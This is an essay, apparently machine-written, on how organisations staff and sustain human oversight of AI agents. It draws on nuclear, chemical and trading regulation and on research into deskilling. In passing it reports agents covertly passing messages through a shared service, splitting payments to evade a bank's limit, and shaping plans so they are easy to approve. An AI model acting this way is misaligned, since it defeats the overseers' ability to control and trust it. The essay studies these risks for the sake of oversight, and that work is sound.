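Some faults involve two fields, and a person who knows both has the best chance of seeing them. During the development of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), surgeons mistook an artefact in some scans for a lesion because they did not know enough about the machine to doubt the image. The way they were using the machine had caused the artefact. An engineer would have recognised it, but the engineers were not reading the scans. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to work out what was happening and correct the procedure.

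An example with invented numbers shows how a team can miss such a fault. Suppose each specialist thinks of their half of the heater problem 80 per cent of the time. If their chances are independent, both do so in 64 per cent of cases. But each half seems harmless by itself, so they may never mention it. If they put the halves together in 50 per cent of those cases, the team catches the fault 32 per cent of the time. A dual expert who knows each field slightly less well, and thinks of each half 70 per cent of the time, catches it 49 per cent of the time. The team would do better than the dual expert only if it put the halves together in more than about 77 per cent of the cases where both specialists thought of their half.

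One person can also decide without consulting anyone else. This matters most during a run, when the agent is waiting for an answer or is already doing damage. Even one person may be too slow, though, since an agent can delete a database in seconds.

Relying on one person with both kinds of expertise has drawbacks. Such people are scarce. They fall ill, go on holiday and get tired, and nobody else checks for what they miss. If they are also the agent's user, they may want the job finished and be less inclined to look for reasons to stop it.

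### The case for several people

A database manager and a security specialist are easier to hire than one person who is both, and several departments can share the security specialist. Team members can also review different things. For medical AI, Ditz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one overseer watches the system's technical performance across many cases while doctors evaluate the individual outputs.

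Several people can also catch one another's mistakes. If two overseers each miss 30 per cent of unsafe plans, and their misses are independent, only 9 per cent get past both. If they have the same blind spots, as many as 30 per cent can. A team of specialists may benefit less, because some faults may be visible to only one of them. If only the risk specialist can see what is wrong with keeping a backup on the same disk as the original data, the other two provide no second check on it. A team gets both breadth and independent checks only if at least two of its members could notice each important fault.

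The team also needs a rule for turning opinions into a decision. Under majority voting, the backup would go ahead by two votes to one, because only one specialist understands the objection. Letting any member block a plan avoids this but produces more false alarms. If each of three specialists wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe plans, independently of the others, the team would hold up about 27 per cent of them. Out of 990 safe plans, that is about 268, compared with 99 for one overseer with the same error rate. Someone who understands the objections has to settle them quickly.

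People with different expertise also need practice working together. The physicists and engineers who developed radar thought about the same circuits in different ways, and the historian Peter Galison describes how they gradually built up a simplified common language. Members of a new team may use a word like "idle" in different senses without realising it. When two people share responsibility for stopping a system, each may leave it to the other.

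### The adviser in the control room

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that control room crews needed to get better at recognising and diagnosing such events, so it required every plant to have a Shift Technical Advisor on duty from January 1980. *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane, 2021), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, recounts this history. Advisers needed a degree or equivalent in science or engineering, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. They advised the shift supervisor but could not operate the controls or command the crew. One adviser could serve more than one reactor at the same site.

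The NRC had chosen a team in which the operators knew how to run the plant and an adviser, who took no part in running it, contributed engineering and accident analysis. But it meant the adviser's post to last only until supervisors were better qualified and control rooms had better displays. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to give the adviser's job to a senior operator already on the shift who had the adviser's qualifications. It said it preferred this arrangement, ideally with the shift manager doing both jobs.

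Four years later, the NRC praised the advisers for providing "an independent engineering and accident assessment capability". This is in tension with its earlier preference for combining the two roles, since a shift manager who is also the adviser has nobody independent to question their commands. Both arrangements were still in use in 2021, when every operating power reactor in the United States had an adviser on shift, either in a separate post or in one combined with a senior operator's. Doane does not compare how well the two worked, so we know that a cautious regulator was willing to accept both, but not which is safer.

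The same paper explains why the NRC's staff allowed one plant design to have no adviser. In that design, by NuScale, three operators could run up to 12 small reactors. At existing plants, the adviser typically works out the state of the most important safety functions from several separate instruments, but NuScale's displays do this automatically. In the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, automatic systems keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours without operator action, so the crew would have plenty of time to phone for help. The staff also watched crews handle simulated events successfully.

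Firms that use agents could apply the same reasoning. If the heater firm's database keeps deleted accounts hidden for 30 days before erasing them, the overseer doesn't have to know everything on the day of the job, because someone in customer service has time to notice that a buyer's account is missing. For newer reactor designs, NRC guidance covers a more flexible rule, under which the applicant must describe how engineering expertise will be available to the operators on shift in all plant conditions, without necessarily creating a fixed post. An organisation could usefully do the same for its overseers.

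### A team that tries to break the design

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to look for dangers in the design of a plant. A team goes through the design line by line, using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to ask what would happen if each part departed from what the designer intended. In the database plan, "more" would lead the team to ask what happens if the agent deletes more accounts than it should, and "no" would lead them to ask what happens if the backup is empty.

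American plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must carry out a hazard analysis, and HAZOP is one of the accepted methods. The regulation, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a team with expertise in engineering and in running the process. The team must include at least one employee with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. Knowledge of the plant and knowledge of the method are separate requirements, though one member may meet more than one of the requirements.

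In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) describes from his own experience how HAZOP studies go wrong. He recommends a leader who is an expert in the method, not the design, but who knows enough engineering to follow and lead the discussion. The leader should also be independent of the project, because a design engineer tends to defend the design and a project manager the budget. This leader resembles the risk practitioner who has learned the language of the domain. The rest of the team supplies the detailed knowledge, so a HAZOP combines several specialists with a leader who has some of both kinds of expertise.

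A design review is used to check whether a design will work, while a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is used to look for ways it could fail. Feltoe thinks the two need different mindsets that cannot coexist. If he is right, even someone with both kinds of expertise may struggle to apply them in a single reading of a plan. The remedy is to hold the design review before the HAZOP. Feltoe calls skipping the design review a common failure.

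He also notes a limit to saving specialists' time by keeping them merely on call. They can answer questions that other people raise, but they do not help to find the problems. In the heater firm, the risk specialist could phone the records manager whenever something was unclear. But only the records manager would think to ask whether the notes column contains door codes, so the records manager has to read the plan.

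Teams have social problems as well. A dominant member, especially the leader's boss, can intimidate the others into silence. Some design engineers answer every question by explaining why the failure can't happen. Feltoe asks them to assume that the safeguards have failed, work out what would follow, and only then consider how good the safeguards are. An agent can defend its plan at least as fluently as an engineer, so an overseer might ask it to do the same.

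These are one practitioner's observations, not measurements of how many hazards different teams find. A HAZOP can also take days, which makes sense for a plant that will run for decades but is far too slow for every plan an agent produces. A firm could still do one study for a type of job, such as paying suppliers, and use the findings to set limits for every later run. The American regulation requires plants to repeat the analysis at least every five years. Agents change much faster than chemical plants, so firms would have to repeat theirs more often.

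### Traders and the people who watch them

Investment firms already supervise software that acts faster than people can follow. The European Union's Regulation 2017/589 covers firms that use algorithms to trade in financial markets, and it specifies what their staff must know in more detail than the AI Act, which requires "necessary competence". Under its chapter on *General organisational requirements*, a firm must have enough staff with technical knowledge of its trading systems and strategies, how to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal obligations.

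The trader in charge of the algorithm must watch the trading as it happens, and so must either the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function. This second party must not answer to the trader and must be able to challenge them. The firm therefore can't satisfy the rule with one person, however knowledgeable.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, need "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and must be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. A general understanding is less than interactional expertise, but this contact could help them acquire that expertise. Compliance staff must also have access to the function that cancels all of the firm's outstanding orders, or be able to reach someone who does.

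The law separates traders from those who control them so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. The preamble to the version the European Commission adopted, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), adds the aim of "reduced dependency on a single person or unit". Neither reason has much to do with a lack of knowledge. A trader who understood risk perfectly could still have a motive to hide a loss. The same applies to an overseer whose bonus depends on how many jobs the agent completes.

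In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), recommends that traders, risk managers and compliance staff jointly set the limits that software applies to each order, with help from IT staff, because each group has different expertise. ESMA also recommends that traders should not be able to override the firmest limits alone, or avoid them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones, the same method the invoice agent planned to use to get round the bank's limit.

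This partly answers the complaint that teams are slow. The team can take weeks to agree on a limit, which the software then applies instantly. People still have to watch for what the limits don't cover. A rule also doesn't guarantee good practice. When ESMA and national regulators examined these controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, they found that most firms had them but ran them in different ways, and not always robustly.

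### Experts who only rule answers out

Sometimes even a team cannot say what the right answer is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; accepted for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) proposes a way to measure an AI system's accuracy in such cases. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not heart disease. With enough judgements of this kind from specialists in different fields, it is possible to work out how often the AI is right.

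The method works on multiple-choice questions. Each question has K options, exactly one of which is correct, and each option belongs to one specialist. For every question, the organisers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the answer is theirs. If the specialist says yes, the organisers know the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they can exclude that option, and they then check whether it is the one the AI chose. The formula for accuracy based on the exclusions is

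accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r

where r is the share of exclusions that hit the AI's answer.

Suppose an AI answers 200 questions with five options each, and the specialists rule out its answer 10 times. Then r is 0.05, and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80 per cent. If the specialists make no mistakes, they never rule out a correct answer. When the AI is wrong, it has chosen one of four wrong options, so a random exclusion rules out its answer one time in four. Ruling out its answer 10 times therefore suggests about 40 wrong answers out of 200. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of exclusions that miss the AI's answer, or 1 − r.

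An exclusion contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many exclusions to be equally precise, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's true accuracy. With five options and an accuracy of 80 per cent, that is 4.75 times as many, or 950 exclusions in place of 200 full answers. With only 200 exclusions, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 200 full answers.

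The exclusions must also be random. If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. The AI would rarely have chosen that option, so there would be few hits and the estimate would be too high.

In the paper's tests, the accuracy estimated from exclusions was close for a set of medical abstracts, at 68.8 per cent compared with 70.4 per cent from full answers. It was much less reliable for a small set of Japanese financial reports, where the AI had to choose among 16 industries. The estimate there was 10.8 per cent, with a typical error of around 16 points, compared with 19.4 per cent from full answers. No specialists took part in either test, and Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from answers they already had. The tests therefore confirm the arithmetic but do not show how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart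 disease.

The method can help an organisation decide how far to trust an agent in general, but it is less useful for deciding whether to approve a particular plan. An estimate that an agent is right 80 per cent of the time doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

Judging a plan also differs from answering a multiple-choice question, which can be settled by ruling out all but one of the listed answers. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a plan could cause harm. Yin and colleagues suggest extending the method to debugging, where engineers responsible for different components could each confirm that a fault did not come from theirs. This works if the fault is in one component, but if it comes from the way two components interact, both engineers could honestly say that theirs is fine. Similarly, the records manager and the risk specialist could each find no problem with deleting the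 idle accounts and miss a harm that arises from the interaction between their two areas.

### Diverse supervisors

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, November 2026) applies the idea of a mixed team to agents. It recommends that several supervisors assess an agent's risky actions before the agent carries them out. The supervisors can be people, AI systems or both. Some may look at different concerns, which provides breadth. Others may examine the same concern with different models, evidence or methods, which provides the independent checks that a team of specialists can lack.

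In one example, agents are supposed to work on a test separately, but one of them uses a permitted tool to upload a message to a shared software service, where the others could read it. A supervisor who checks only whether the agent may use the tool would find nothing wrong, but one who considers the effects on other agents and systems would see that the message gives the agents a way to communicate.

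Lu suggests that supervisors form their opinions separately before comparing them. This should prevent a confident member from swaying the rest, but the comparison matters just as much, because nobody would learn about the door codes or the missing sales records if the heater firm's specialists each returned only "approve". When a person makes the final decision, Lu wants them to see the possible consequences, the evidence, the assumptions, and any uncertainty or disagreement. If the assumption "the sales records are stored elsewhere" were written down, for example, the records manager could correct it.

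The proposal requires computing and reviewers' effort, and it adds delay. Lu also warns that supervisors may rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement does not establish that an action is safe. Lu reports no experiment, and the proposal is for testing AI systems before release. An organisation that uses agents every day has many more actions to review and tolerates fewer false alarms.

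The firm could reduce the burden by deciding in advance which steps need which supervisors, as Lu recommends. In the database plan, the records manager could check the merged records alone if the agent worked on a copy. Software could reject any backup stored on the same disk as the original data. The deletion and the transfer to the outside service may be impossible to undo, so all three specialists should discuss them together. For the final tests, Lu proposes an independent verifier whose criteria and records the agent cannot change. If customer data started leaving the firm without permission, anyone who noticed should be able to stop the agent without waiting for the others to agree.

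## How supervisors lose skills, and how beginners fail to acquire them

A firm needs people who know the work, however it divides up the job of overseeing an agent. Once the agent does that work, skilled people can lose their ability because they no longer use it, which researchers call deskilling, and beginners can fail to acquire it. Suppose the heater firm's records manager learned which customers share an email address by merging records by hand. After some years of approving the agent's merges, the manager may have forgotten part of this, and a successor who has only ever approved merges may never learn it.

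Losing a skill is easier to notice than never acquiring it. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, people who lose a skill do worse on assessments they used to pass, and the remedy is, in principle, simply to bring back the practice. A beginner has no earlier results to compare against, so the firm may not discover the gap until the agent makes a mistake that nobody catches.

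### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of both problems is more than forty years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers automate the normal running of a plant and leave the operator to watch it and take over when something goes wrong.
2. To take over, the operator needs physical skill at the controls and enough knowledge of the process to work out what is wrong.
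3. Both fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one.
4. The operator has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than normal running.
5. New operators never run the plant by hand, so they do not build up the knowledge in the first place.

Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could fill the gap, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. She concluded that the most reliable systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

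In studies she cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. But those studies compared different people, not the same people before and after years of watching automation, and her point about later generations was a prediction.

An overseer of an AI agent seldom takes over the controls, so physical skills matter less than they did in Bainbridge's plants. Unfortunately, knowledge may fade more than physical skills do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research on pilots by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

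### The argument applied to agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The table lists the steps of their case and the evidence they cite for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can follow, so people start approving without close attention | Research on attention and automation, users' own accounts, reports of approval fatigue |
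| People who rely on AI lose skills that they need to judge it | Studies of other automated systems, self-reports, brain recordings of people writing essays with AI |
| Beginners who rely on AI do not build those skills | Research on critical thinking and on learning new tasks |
| Overseers get worse at catching an agent's errors | Interviews about developers' shortcuts, studies of people who mistake fluent answers for accurate ones |
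| Careless approvals become training data, and agents learn to write plans that are easy to approve | No direct evidence, though studies show that people prefer and trust flattering models |

The evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Interviews in which developers describe their shortcuts show how they check an agent's work now, but not whether they checked it better a year ago. Brain recordings of people writing with AI do not show that those people have become worse at writing alone. Mitchell and her colleagues are right to call the final step a "potential" feedback loop, because it is plausible but nobody has observed the whole loop.

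The slogan is also slightly misleading. Bainbridge argues that people lose skill because they stop doing the work, not because they supervise it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes their own in the afternoon is still practising.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it is working. That difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but people might still get used to it, and only measuring the same overseers over time could settle whether they do.

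The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar case with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing contracts. Such a lawyer might well stop noticing when an important clause is missing, but the article has no data on whether or when this happens.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

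Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

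| Period | AI | Examinations | Doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

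The doctors may have found fewer adenomas for reasons other than AI eroding their skills. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, partly because Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not affected their skills. Osmani also asks whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits.

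Detection in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the first period's 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system had increased detection by about a fifth, so the rate should have risen above 28.4 per cent if the patients were alike in both periods and the doctors searched as carefully as before whenever the AI was on. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on.

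Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more typical ones. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors were moving their effort elsewhere. With AI watching the screen, a doctor might concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel wall and on judging which growths matter. This could be a sensible division of labour on days when the AI is on, but on other days nobody is doing the AI's share of the watching. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

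A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the two periods without AI.

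This is reassuring, but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary.

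Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal", although doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

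On this evidence, doctors may search less carefully while AI does part of the searching, but there is little sign that they forget how to search. Even a temporary lapse would matter for an overseer, because an agent can make a serious mistake while the overseer is relying on it.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Only half could use a chat assistant, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding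 the concepts behind Trio.

The people with AI scored lower on the quiz. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

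The gap was largest for questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

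| What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |

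People who asked AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who had no AI, and took only slightly longer than those who had AI write everything. People who relied on AI to check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. That result is a warning for overseers, who may be tempted to ask an agent whether its own work is correct.

However, Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a way of working, so the people who asked for explanations may have been more curious or known more to begin with. The highest score also comes from only two people. The habits in the table are worth testing, but these results do not prove that adopting them would preserve learning.

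More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The trial therefore shows that people who can already program learn less about a new tool when they use AI, but it doesn't show whether using AI keeps novices from becoming programmers. People at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how much either group remembered later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because an agent's user has to think up fewer questions, but they did not test an agent.

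Other experiments have had mostly similar results. In the randomised trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had received help from AI gave up more easily and did worse on their own. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review of studies in which people did better with AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it.

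A trial with novice programmers had a different result. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), learners who used an AI code generator got further with their tasks and made fewer errors. When they later worked without it, they did as well as learners who had never had it, and a week later they did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. They also had to modify code by hand between the tasks in which AI wrote it, which may have given them the practice that people in Shen and Tamkin's trial could skip.

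In medicine, it is still unclear how trainees who use AI will later perform without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped trainees find more adenomas while they were using it, but the review names their later performance without it as the priority for research. Data on how AI affects learning are also limited more generally. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the largest datasets on AI use, with few exceptions, contain nothing about what people learned, and the experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants at most.

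### What engineers at Anthropic fear losing

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The rest needed their supervision, and some of them worried that using Claude was weakening the skills they needed to supervise it. One said that when producing output is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

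More than half of those surveyed used Claude every day to fix errors in code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people without AI seemed to learn most from fixing errors, so these engineers may be handing over some of their most useful practice. The survey recorded what people feared, but nobody tested whether their skills had declined. Those surveyed also work for Anthropic, so they have a stake in the product and unusually early access to it. Some said they could now take on kinds of programming that they would previously have avoided.

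They also talked to one another less. One engineer said that junior colleagues asked questions less often. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports a similar change, based on interviews with 13 junior developers. Twelve of them described asking AI, instead of senior colleagues, how to write something or which tool to use. The juniors still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design.

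This could leave juniors with less interactional expertise, since they talk less with practitioners. The questions that disappeared were probably the least interesting, and a junior who asks only about design might learn more from each conversation. But small questions also give people a reason to talk, and a senior colleague who comes over to explain an error message may notice a more serious problem on the screen.

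Most of the juniors thought they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. Some had made rules to protect themselves, such as never using a function without understanding the reason for it. One of them had been in the job only four months, so this discipline does not seem to depend on seniority.

### AI as a tutor

AI can do a learner's work or help the learner do it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which students practised with GPT-4 for four sessions of 90 minutes. Those who could get direct answers scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. Those whose version gave hints without answers showed no such loss. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class.

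Outside the classroom, people choose how to use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for patterns of practice typical of AI use. Among most users, those whose practice fit these patterns more closely improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for leading contests that ban AI, and some of them did better without AI after their practice shifted further towards these patterns.

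The researchers suggest that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute for practice. The data fit this explanation, but the users who qualified may have been more talented or more determined. Both kinds of user can hand in the same work, so an employer would need to test them without AI to find out which had learned from it.

### Skills an overseer could do without

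Supervisors would not need some of the skills they lose. For example, an accountant who can no longer add long columns of figures by hand can still notice that a total is ten times too large. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions from their quiz, partly because they expect details such as the exact form of a command to matter less as AI improves.

It is hard to know in advance which skills are safe to lose, because people often learn a skill they need by practising one they don't. Few overseers will have to write a program from memory, but programmers learn to find errors partly by making them. The same may be true of bookkeeping. Nobody needs to enter invoices by hand when software can do it, but someone who has entered thousands of them knows what an ordinary invoice looks like.

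People who lose the ability to do a job may still be able to judge it. If Collins and Evans are right, an overseer could keep a sound understanding by talking regularly with people who still do the work. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked alone, and the programmers' quiz came closer to measuring judgement, but neither tested whether people could still spot an unsafe plan.

### Whether risk knowledge fades too

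None of these studies measured risk knowledge, so we can only infer whether it fades in the same way. The closest thing to evidence in Anthropic's survey is a remark by a security engineer, who described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. The engineer thought it took experience to see the danger. If so, it matters whether that experience lasts, but the remark is not evidence of how long it does.

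Delegating work to an agent may take away less practice with risk knowledge than with domain knowledge. Many programmers rarely think about security while they write code, so they lose little security practice when an agent writes the code for them. Specialists who investigate data losses could even get more practice if agents cause more losses.

People who learn about danger from their own mistakes may learn less about it when an agent does the work. A bookkeeper who once nearly paid a fraudster is likely to remember to phone the supplier before paying. If an agent handles the payments and someone else deals with the frauds, the bookkeeper's successor will have no such memory. Reading about the case may not give the successor the habit of looking for the next fraud.

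The habit of looking for harm may also fade sooner than the knowledge behind it. Many of the code reviewers Braz and colleagues studied seemed to know enough to find a security flaw but looked for one only when reminded. Similarly, an overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless plans might still know how invoice fraud works but no longer think to check for it. They might also come to believe serious harm is rarer than it is.

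Researchers could test this by having people review plans with hidden dangers before they start overseeing agents and again after several months, and comparing them with a group who still do the work themselves. The tests would also need to include safe plans, to show whether overseers had become worse at telling dangerous plans from safe ones or only less willing to flag a plan as dangerous.

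## Where future overseers will come from

Even if today's overseers keep their skills, they will eventually retire. Dual experts, who know both the domain and its risks well enough to judge a plan, are especially hard to replace because most of them have served two apprenticeships, one after the other.

### Two apprenticeships in a row

The heater firm's records manager spent years learning how customer records work. To become a dual expert, the manager would need to spend several more years investigating data losses, or working closely with people who do. Few people make this move, because someone who has just become good at a job, and earns accordingly, would have to start again as a beginner, often without a promotion at the end. The second apprenticeship also depends on data losses happening, so a firm that has one serious loss a year can't teach many people how to investigate them.

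A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how slowly the supply of dual experts responds to a change in hiring. Suppose 100 beginners enter an occupation each year, and 60 per cent of them become domain experts after eight years. A tenth of those domain experts also gain enough risk experience to become dual experts, who then work for 25 years. The occupation gains six dual experts a year. Once as many retire as arrive, their total number is

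100 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 25 = 150

Suppose employers halve the number of beginners they hire. Nothing changes for eight years, because people who started before the cut are still in training. After that, three new dual experts arrive each year while six retire, and the total falls until it reaches 75.

| Years since the cut | Dual experts if hiring stays at 50 a year | Dual experts if hiring returns to 100 after 8 years |
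|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 150 | 150 |
| 16 | 126 | 126 |
| 24 | 102 | 126 |
| 33 | 75 | 126 |
| 41 | 75 | 150 |

In the last column, employers reduce hiring for eight years and restore it as soon as the number of dual experts begins to fall. The number still drops for another eight years and recovers only when the small cohorts reach retirement, leaving a gap that lasts 33 years.

A real shortage would raise pay, so some people would decide to train and others to retire later. AI might also shorten the eight years. But the model leaves out the time the second apprenticeship takes, so people in a real occupation might take even longer to notice the problem.

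In the model, giving existing domain experts risk experience would also be a faster response than hiring more beginners. The occupation starts with 1,500 domain experts, of whom 1,350 lack risk experience. If 75 of those 1,350 (about one in 18) gained it, they would offset the entire eventual loss until they retired.

### Fewer beginners in work exposed to AI

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if AI can do many of its tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment in such occupations using American payroll records that cover between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 per cent fewer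 young workers than if they had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Agents are designed to do whole tasks, so their spread could add to the losses.

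*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations. It used the online résumés of about 65 million American workers and identified 10,433 firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms from the start of 2023, and was about 9 per cent lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

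They also found that these firms' advertisements for junior jobs became less likely to include tasks AI can do. A future overseer may still get a junior bookkeeping job, but if it doesn't include entering invoices, it will teach them less about what an ordinary invoice looks like.

More recent data on job advertisements are similar. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

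### Whether AI is the cause

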